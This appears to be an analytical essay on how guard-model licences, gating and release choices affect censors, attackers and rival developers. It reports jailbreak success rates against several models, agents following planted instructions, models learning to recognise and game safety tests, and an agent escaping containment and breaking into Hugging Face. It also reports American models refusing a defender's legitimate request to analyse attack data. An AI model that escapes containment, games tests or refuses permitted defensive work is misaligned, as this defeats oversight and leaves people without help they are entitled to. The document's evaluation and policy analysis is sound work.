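Developers who publish a safety tool can try to keep it from censors and attackers by attaching legal conditions or restricting who gets it. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 open-weight models have permissive licences, which let people do almost anything with the files. Another 17.8% have custom licences that list forbidden uses, and 3.4%, all from Google's Gemma family, come with a separate use policy.

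### The terms on four guard models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the model if they pass on the licence and mark the files they changed. The licence has no clause on harmful uses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) also applies the gpt-oss usage policy, which only requires users to obey applicable law. That policy may not be binding, because a use policy alongside an open-source licence conflicts with the freedoms the licence grants, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* warns that the licence often prevails.

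Meta's Llama Guard 4, which checks both text and images, comes under the Llama 4 licence, according to NVIDIA, which hosts a copy. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) applies to anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the model, and it incorporates the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. That policy forbids espionage, malware, disinformation and the removal of safety measures. It also forbids collecting private information about people unless the collector has a legal right to do so, which many police forces could claim.

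Meta's use policy doesn't list censorship among its prohibited uses. It does forbid violating "the law or others' rights", and a lawyer could argue that freedom of expression is one of those rights. But the examples under that heading are acts such as trafficking, harassment and unlicensed medical practice, so the argument would be weak.

Meta does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle more than text, to companies based in the European Union. If this restriction covers Llama Guard 4, it could affect honest users more than censors, because a forum in Lyon would have no licence to run the model while a censor outside the EU would.

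Google's *ShieldGemma model card* places ShieldGemma 2, a guard model for images, under the *Gemma Terms of Use*. The accompanying *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans malware, attempts to get around safety filters, and tracking or monitoring people without their consent. The ban on monitoring has no exception for lawful purposes, which makes it the clearest rule against surveillance in any of these terms.

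Google also forbids automated decisions in areas that affect "material or individual rights or well-being". An automatic filter on political posts arguably makes such decisions, but Google lists this rule among its rules on content meant to mislead, and its examples include finance, employment and housing. Read broadly, the rule would also forbid ordinary moderation, which is ShieldGemma's purpose.

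CHILLGuard, the guard model for Chinese content rules, is released under CC BY-NC 4.0. This Creative Commons licence allows people to copy and adapt a work for noncommercial purposes if they credit its makers. A start-up that sells a chatbot couldn't use CHILLGuard to catch threats, but a government office that used it to delete posts, without charging anybody, might well count as noncommercial.

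| Tool | Political censorship | Surveillance | Attack | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Not forbidden where legal | Not forbidden where legal | Forbidden where illegal | OpenAI |
| Llama Guard 4 | Not mentioned | Espionage forbidden, data collection allowed with a legal right | Forbidden | Meta |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Not mentioned | Forbidden without consent | Forbidden | Google |
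| CHILLGuard | Allowed if noncommercial | Allowed if noncommercial | Allowed if noncommercial | Its developers |

"Allowed" here refers only to the licence, since hacking and fraud remain crimes whatever a licence permits. The last column matters because a licence is an agreement between a developer and a user. People whose posts a filter deletes are not party to that agreement, so they would probably have no claim under it. CHILLGuard's developers built the model to enforce China's content rules, so they would also have little reason to object to a censor using it.

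### Whether a court would uphold the terms

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American courts would enforce most such terms. A traditional licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. A court might regard a model's weights as purely functional, which would put them outside copyright, and users would then not need the developer's permission.

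Henderson and Lemley have similar doubts about model-written text. Their reasoning could also weaken the licences on safety datasets, since language models wrote many of the prompts and answers in those datasets.

A developer could argue instead that the user broke a contract. Some American courts won't enforce a contract that restricts copying material that copyright doesn't protect, though others are more willing. A contract also binds only people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley show a page on Hugging Face where visitors could use an image generator from Stability AI without seeing a link to any terms.

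Google requires anyone who passes on a Gemma model to hold the next user to the same use restrictions. But if someone uploads a copy without those terms, people who download it may never have agreed to them.

Laws against hacking don't prohibit removing refusals from a downloaded model. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer don't commit the offence of exceeding their access merely by using it in a forbidden way. Henderson and Lemley apply this ruling to downloaded models, reasoning that the developer has already given the user the whole model, so there is no locked part to break into. The US Copyright Office has also taken the position that getting around a model's safeguards doesn't violate the law against breaking copy protection.

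Henderson and Lemley think a court could enforce a narrow, specific ban that has little to do with copying if the user clearly accepted it. Companies may also obey terms that a court might not enforce, to avoid a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley's analysis covers only American law, but Meta's and Google's licences both require disputes to go to California courts.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, some developers had suspended accounts to enforce their terms, but none had sued for damages or a court order to stop violations. People had used Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's open image generator, to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its terms almost universally forbid, yet no developer sued them. San Francisco's city attorney did sue, under public law, the operators of websites that used altered open models this way.

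Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to prohibit, because terms of use reflect a company's interests and nobody votes on them. Their solution suits fraud and malware, which most countries already prohibit. It does little about state censorship, because the government using the tool would have to pass the law against it.

### When the user is a state

A 2024 case shows how little a use policy restrains a state. That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's policy banned military use and espionage, and the company said any use by China's army was unauthorised. Reuters knew about the tool because its makers had described it in a paper. A censorship office would have little reason to publish such a description.

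Under its current licence, Meta can end the agreement with anyone who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model. But Meta can't check whether a foreign army has deleted it. It could sue in California, where the defendant might claim a foreign state's immunity from American lawsuits or ignore the judgment. Google reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses of Gemma "remotely or otherwise", but it can't disable an ordinary file of weights once somebody has copied it to a private computer.

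The same month, Meta opened Llama to American agencies and contractors. *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* lists Lockheed Martin and Oracle among the partners and notes that Meta's published policy prohibited military use. Meta was free to waive its own rule. A developer can therefore choose who is exempt from its use policy, and could exempt a friendly government from a ban on censorship just as easily.

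### How restrictions disappear from copies

Terms can only influence people who see them, and they often disappear as people build on each other's work. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from datasets to models to software that uses the models. It found 136,375 GitHub projects with code that runs models from Hugging Face, covering 6,999 models. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence.

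The loss was almost total for licences that restrict how people use a model. Only 0.4% of applications built on such models had a licence of the same type. For noncommercial licences, the type that CHILLGuard has, the share was 20.7% from dataset to model and 6.7% from model to application. If the two steps are independent, the proportion that keeps the restriction all the way is roughly

0.207 × 0.067 ≈ 0.014

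or 14 in every 1,000.

An application counted in these figures may still be legal, because a programmer can publish their own code under a permissive licence while the model it runs keeps its old terms. But Jewitt and colleagues found that use-restricting licences commonly require an application to include the original terms, so leaving them out would usually be a breach. Someone who downloads an application without those terms may never learn that the model's use is restricted.

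Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared each with the models people had made from it. Licences tended to change from restrictive to permissive, for example from Meta's Llama 3 licence to Apache 2.0. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to follow the original terms.

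A hosting site can enforce a licence without going to court by removing a model that breaches it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model altered to sing in the voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The site's staff cited a ban on political uses in the licence of a project that the model was built on. The ban was easy to enforce because the model was public and its purpose was obvious.

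In that case, a use restriction led to the removal of a model that depicted a head of state. A ban on "political use" meant to stop censors would also cover satirists and campaigners, who are more likely than a ministry to publish what they make. A clause against restricting lawful political speech would target censors more precisely, but it would not settle whose law decides what is lawful.

### What different gates stop

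Gating means requiring identification, approval or accepted terms before a download or use. The lightest form is a click-through page. To download ShieldGemma 2 from Hugging Face, users have to log in and accept Google's licence, and Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card* states that requests are "processed immediately". This takes honest users a minute and leaves a record that somebody accepted the terms, which could help in a contract dispute, but a censor can accept them too.

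Approval by request puts a person or committee between the user and the file. It can turn away an applicant who gives no name or openly works for a censorship office. It also delays everyone else, and reviewers may favour universities they have heard of over a volunteer who moderates a small forum. The main weakness is that each approved user receives a complete copy. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing the file on. The probability that at least one of them does is

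1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

After one leak, the gate stops only people who don't look for the leaked copy.

Verification ties access to a checked identity or qualification. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes this for hosted models, using the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The wording doesn't show whether the user is a vaccine researcher or an attacker, who might ask it as one of several harmless-looking questions whose answers together explain how to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect.

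In Wybitul's system, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what verification each requires. Basic biology stays open. Instructions for a gene-editing technique require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. While the model writes an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse and explain how to get one, or allow a borderline answer but record it for review.

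A one-time identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even a badly tuned system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. No one has built the proposed system, however, and Wybitul acknowledges that it could expose users to surveillance and exclude researchers in countries without the necessary certificates.

Developers keep the most control over a tool when they host it themselves and keep its weights private. If the tool is a guard model that applies policies written by customers, the host would receive each policy and could refuse one that bans criticism of a president. But a forum using the tool has to send its members' posts to another company and accept that company's judgment about the forum's rules. People who moderate private or encrypted communities may be unable to share posts this way.

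| Gate | What it stops | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through terms | People who won't create an account or accept the terms | A few minutes |
| Approval by request | Anonymous or openly unsuitable applicants, until a copy leaks | Delay, and rejection of people without known employers |
| Verified users of a hosted model | People without the right identity or qualification | Loss of privacy, and exclusion where no certificate exists |
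| Service access without weights | Retraining, steering and removal of refusals, unless the host offers them | Sending messages to the host and depending on it |

None of these gates would do much to slow a capable censor, who can already download Qwen3Guard or a general model.

### Hugging Face and the refused attack data

In July 2026, an autonomous agent built with OpenAI technology escaped its containment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help analyse the data from the attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that leading American models declined because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released the month before.

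The models refused because a stolen log or a piece of malware looks the same whoever submits it, and hackers in other recent attacks had got help from models by claiming to do defensive work. OpenAI had designed GPT-5.6 Sol to block such tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity to an older model.

Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, argued afterwards that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. His company hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the problem he described is real. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argued more generally that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can use capable models without them. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, thought American companies should control who gets which abilities rather than simply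 remove the limits.

OpenAI did roughly what Kothari suggested. By 21 July, it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders more help from its models. Hugging Face had needed that help days earlier. A well-known company could get approval quickly once the incident was public, whereas a small hospital or school under attack might wait longer. Verified access would work better in emergencies if organisations could register beforehand.

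The case involved one company, and AsiaOne doesn't report how the requests were worded or how much time the company lost to the refusals. Still, the case shows that a limit on hosted models can lead an honest user to switch to an ungated one, as an attacker could have done too. Here the switch also helped a foreign competitor.

### The argument over secrecy

Many security specialists distrust any defence that depends on hiding how a system works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy steals the design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder. They object to relying on secrecy, because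 a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and secrecy keeps out outsiders who could have found and reported it.

The tradition allows researchers to delay publication through coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes after allowing time for a repair. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who notes that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the faults promptly.

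This reasoning applies well to a guard model's mistakes. Because researchers in Taiwan could run Qwen3Guard themselves and compare it with their own model, they could show that it flagged harmless questions about politics. If Alibaba had offered the model only to approved customers, the company might have excluded such critics.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies less well to guard models than to ciphers, because a cipher has a secret key that its owner can change if an enemy learns it. A guard with fixed categories has no key, so an attacker with a copy can practise on the same filter that a service uses. An operator who writes a private policy for a configurable guard has something closer to a key, but keeping the policy secret also prevents users from seeing the rules.

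The argument that publication leads to fixes doesn't apply to censorship. When a ministry gives gpt-oss-safeguard a list of forbidden opinions, the model works as designed, so there is no flaw to repair. Openness can still help outsiders predict which posts the model would block, if they know or can guess the policy.

The right way to disclose a jailbreak depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats a hosted chatbot can tell the company, wait for a fix and then publish, as with any software fault. Waiting helps much less with an open-weight model, since the developer can't fix the copies people already have. It could still give the developer time to change the next release.

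Verified access is the better choice for help that would be dangerous in the wrong hands and that few people can get elsewhere, such as detailed answers about pathogens or a leading hosted model's most advanced hacking capabilities. Verification makes little sense for an ordinary guard model, because good ungated ones exist and small forums and volunteer moderators would struggle most with the paperwork. It also establishes who a customer is, but not which rules they will enforce later. A police force could pass every check when buying software to find images of child abuse, then add a policy against announcing protests.

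Legal restrictions can slow safety research too. Meta's policy forbids removing a model's safety measures and has no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers say such terms discourage them from testing released models. A cautious university may obey a clause that a court would never enforce, even though criminals ignore it. Developers could reduce this problem by explicitly permitting safety testing in their terms, without weakening whatever legal force the other clauses have.

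## Weighing misuse against safer models from rival developers

The main argument for sharing safety tools with rivals is that a dangerous model can harm people far from its developer's country. Somebody in Belgium could use a Chinese model to attack a hospital in Canada. If an American safety tool made that model harder to misuse, the hospital would benefit regardless of Canada's relations with China.

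Chinese models are popular enough for this to matter. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that such models are already common across the American economy and that much of their use is hard to track.

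The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. It has also warned that open models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, developers and government institutes now consider a major AI-assisted terrorist attack a credible concern.

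Rivals have shared safety technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, in the early 1960s. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

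Locks on Soviet warheads are an imperfect comparison for AI safety tools. A better lock gave the Soviet government more control over its weapons but not over what its citizens said, whereas a configurable guard model could help a government control both its AI systems and what its citizens say.

### Safety tests of Chinese models

In early 2025, DeepSeek's models were easy to misuse. For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test questions based on the 31 risks in the Chinese content rules and asked them in Chinese and English. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers without jailbreaks.

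| Category | V3, Chinese | R1, Chinese | V3, English | R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 4.5 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 59.5 |
| Discrimination | 14.1 | 27.3 | 21.1 | 54.3 |
| Commercial violations | 12.4 | 28.0 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 6.1 | 19.7 | 9.4 | 66.1 |

Jailbreaks raised V3's rate of unsafe answers to between 95 and 100% in many categories. Other Chinese developers did much better. Tencent's Hunyuan, for example, gave unsafe answers only 1.9% of the time on average under the same jailbreaks.

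The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek again that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. The commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so the evaluation also served a political purpose. But Ying and colleagues, most of whom work in China, had already found similar weaknesses.

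Newer Chinese models refuse nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, but simple tricks still work on many of them. The research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. According to its *Security Stress Test*, the model blocked every direct request, but low-skill attacks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. One of these attacks was a public jailbreak for the previous model, which worked unchanged.

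In November 2026, FAR.AI found the same pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but up to 99.4% when testers added one short, reusable piece of text (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on its systems, did better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public methods for hijacking agents worked on it. It answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models.

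However, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on known software faults. Its safeguards seem to react more to openly malicious wording than to the task itself. Moonshot's Kimi K3 behaved similarly in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the network attack's 32 steps, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

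Some of the American models' advantage over Chinese models may come from guard models rather than from the chat models themselves, because CAISI tested the two groups under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights, without any filters that its developer might add to a hosted service. It tested the American models with the safeguards the public gets, including separate classifiers for dangerous subjects where the developer had switched them on.

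The security company Gray Swan also publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives a single jailbreak attempt a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst overall.

Good scores may also become harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

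Outsiders have to do much of this testing because Chinese developers publish so few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine models had results by launch (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026)). The companies may have run other tests privately.

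These results suggest that another dataset of plainly worded dangerous requests would add little, since the newest models already refuse them. Better protection against jailbreaks would help more, as would classifiers that recognise a dangerous task even when the request contains no malicious wording. For open-weight models, the most useful tools would be those whose effects users can't easily remove.

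### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot used such a method in October 2026. It built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and noticed the model got steadily better at exploiting software faults as training went on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this skill to security material in the general text and code used in the middle of training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed.

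Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed security flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing, which is usually the most serious kind of break-in.

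| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The figures for K3 and DeepSeek come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the filtering, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The filtering took away 9.5 of them:

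(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 0.17

It therefore cancelled about a sixth of the gain. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker would still have a very capable tool. The effect was probably modest partly because Moonshot started from K3, which had already learned a good deal about software security. Much of the ability to write exploits probably also comes from general coding skill.

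Like other filtering of training data, this filtering should have a longer-lasting effect than a trained refusal, though fine-tuning on security material could still teach the model the missing skills. It also makes the model slightly worse for defenders, who use the same skills to find faults in their own software.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that push hacking ability beyond what any model can already do. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Because this limit is relative, Moonshot could release ever more dangerous models under it if closed models improve quickly.

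Moonshot had several reasons to be careful. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that find software faults (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). The White House had also accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. Whatever its motive, Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, gave up some measurable performance to make an open model less dangerous.

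The case doesn't show that foreign safety tools were responsible for the outcome. Researchers have published a lot about filtering training data, but Moonshot could have had the idea itself, and no account of the release credits an outside tool. The case does show that a tool could help with filtering, since a developer could run a classifier for biological or chemical weapons over its training text and delete whatever it flags. People who download the model could switch off a guard model, but they couldn't switch off this filtering.

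### Why a rival's use might disappoint

A laboratory might use shared methods for political filtering and neglect catastrophic risks. The early DeepSeek results give this some support. In Chinese, both models gave the fewest unsafe answers in the risk group headed by core socialist values, which contains most of the political rules. In English, R1 did worse on that group than on discrimination. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had concentrated on questions a Chinese official might ask.

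The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same group includes terrorism and ethnic hatred. Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave unsafe answers at similar rates in all four groups, from 2.9 to 3.9%. By 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot had also trained their models to refuse direct requests about chemical and biological weapons, so they weren't ignoring those dangers. A narrow weapons classifier would also contain nothing political for a laboratory to adopt.

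Another objection is that rivals will build their own tools anyway. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard already covers ordinary harms, and Chinese authorities have started work on a national safety benchmark (Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). If this is right, sharing does little good, but it also does little harm, because the censor didn't need the shared tool either. The objection is probably weaker for weapons. Any company can collect insults and threats to train a classifier, but dangerous biology questions take specialists to write, and governments keep some of the relevant knowledge secret. The concerns Chen mentions about the Chinese benchmark are data leaks and false answers.

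Shared safety methods can also make a rival's products more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to teach models to refuse harmful requests. This training makes models safer, but it also makes them more useful because people rate helpful answers highly.

A safety tool could help a rival commercially even if it didn't make the model more capable. NIST warned that DeepSeek's security weaknesses could put application developers and consumers at risk. Fixing those weaknesses would remove a reason not to buy its products. The House committee describes the spread of Chinese open models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them, so its members might count a safer Chinese model as a loss for the United States. But that model would also be safer for its customers, many of whom are American.

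### Which safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation between rivals by four risks:

- It could advance the most dangerous abilities of AI systems worldwide.
- It could help a rival catch up with or overtake the leader.
- It could expose other sensitive information, for example about weapons or power grids.
- It could give a rival the chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

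They apply these criteria to four areas of safety work and find verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | Example | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting accidents | Countries could shape the rules to favour their own companies |
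| Infrastructure | Computing power and software for safety research | A rival could use it to build more dangerous systems |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help make weapons | The tests could reveal national security information |

Verification carries less risk because it mostly confirms claims that a developer has already made. Under a treaty limiting the size of training runs, for example, inspectors would check only whether a company had kept to the limit. Protocols also carry less risk because they contain what all sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out the other two areas, and they note that general testing software such as UK AISI's *Inspect* probably reveals nothing sensitive.

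The paper doesn't measure the benefits of cooperation, and none of its criteria directly covers what a government might do to its own citizens with a shared tool. The closest criterion is the risk of harm, but its examples are about one partner harming another.

The criteria give mixed results for guard models. A guard limited to weapons risks is of little use for anything else, but its training data could reveal which facts specialists consider most dangerous. A policy-configurable guard doesn't reveal this information because the user writes the rules. But like shared infrastructure, it can be used for many purposes, including harmful ones.

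The possibility of a backdoor also affects whether a rival would use the tool. The House committee warns that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and a Chinese laboratory could have the same worry about an American guard model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing shared verification tools in the open and paying people to find faults. That might help with guard models too, although people can't read weights the way they can read ordinary code.

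### A simple comparison for a release decision

A developer deciding whether to publish a tool could compare its effects like this:

net benefit = (chance that a rival uses it for safety × added benefit) − (chance that a censor uses it × added harm) − (chance that an attacker uses it × added harm)

The added benefit and harm are what the tool contributes beyond what each user already has. The table shows two cases. All its numbers are invented, and benefits and harms are scored in points on the same arbitrary scale.

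| | Guard for weapons risks only | Fully configurable guard |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's safety use | 20% × 60 = 12.0 | 30% × 20 = 6.0 |
| Censorship | 1% × 5 = 0.05 | 40% × 12 = 4.8 |
| Attack | 10% × 10 = 1.0 | 5% × 4 = 0.2 |
| Net benefit | 10.95 | 1.0 |

In this example, a rival is less likely to adopt the weapons guard, but each use does more good because a single biological attack could kill a great many people. The main harm comes from attackers who practise against a downloaded copy until they find wording it misses.

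The result for the weapons guard hardly depends on the censorship estimate. The harm from attackers would have to be about twelve times as large as estimated to cancel the benefit. The chance that a rival uses the guard matters more, because there is no benefit unless one does. Publishing still does more good than harm if that chance is above about 2%, and Moonshot's filtering is modest evidence that it is.

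For the configurable guard, the result depends mainly on how much it adds to what censors can already do:

| Added harm from censorship | Chance × harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% × 1 = 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 40% × 12 = 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 40% × 30 = 12.0 | −6.2 |

The net benefit becomes negative once the added harm exceeds 14.5. A low estimate of added harm is reasonable for China, whose censors already have good guards. But Chinese laboratories have those guards too, so the added benefit should also be low. If the benefit fell from 20 to 2 and the added harm fell to 1, the net benefit would be zero.

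Deciding whether to release a tool is hardest when a government can't build a good guard model itself. That government might gain a lot from the tool, and its country is unlikely to have a leading AI laboratory whose models the tool could make safer. Nobody has measured how much a configurable guard would add to what such a government can already do, so the developer's decision depends on a guess.

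The formula also considers only rivals, censors and attackers. A configurable guard mostly helps forums, schools and small companies that need their own filter. Including them would raise the guard's net benefit, perhaps by enough to outweigh the harm from censorship. It would raise the weapons guard's net benefit less, because few forums have to deal with people designing pathogens.

### Forms of release

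The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence about each kind of tool, not measurements. "Benefit" means the benefit of a rival developer using the tool.

| Tool | Benefit | Censorship risk | Attack risk | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for weapons risks only | High | Very low | Low to moderate | Open weights, with the harmful training text kept private |
| Policy-configurable guard | Moderate | Low in China, unknown in weaker states | Low | Open weights, with a separate decision for languages that censors can't yet monitor |
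| Methods for filtering training data | High | Moderate | Very low | Published paper, without lists of the most dangerous sources |
| Harmful requests paired with refusals | Low to moderate | Low | Low | Open dataset |
| Detailed harmful answers | Moderate | Low | Moderate to high | Approved researchers only |
| Steering and refusal research | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Published paper, without ready-made removal software |
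| Red-teaming tools | High | Low | Moderate to high | Developers first, then the public |
| Tests of weapons knowledge | High | Very low | High | Governments and vetted testers |
| Verification methods and protocols | Moderate | Very low | Very low | Open development |

Only tools that contain something attackers would struggle to find elsewhere have restricted access. The data-filtering methods pose a moderate censorship risk because censors also filter training data.

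Informed people disagree about whether developers can keep control of powerful AI. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people once capable models are freely available elsewhere. If he is right, withholding safety tools wouldn't stop dangerous models from spreading and could leave them with weaker safeguards. The House committee wants the United States to build its own competitive open models, share information about threats and penalise companies that extract abilities from American models. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) argues that closed models aren't inherently safer and that countries have to cooperate.

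Researchers also disagree about which tools matter. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at Cambridge, says much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which can let it run code and open files. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face also wants safety work to extend beyond the model to the permissions an agent receives and the isolated environments it runs in. If they are right, some of the most valuable tools to share would be those that limit what an agent can do on a computer, which a censor would have little use for.
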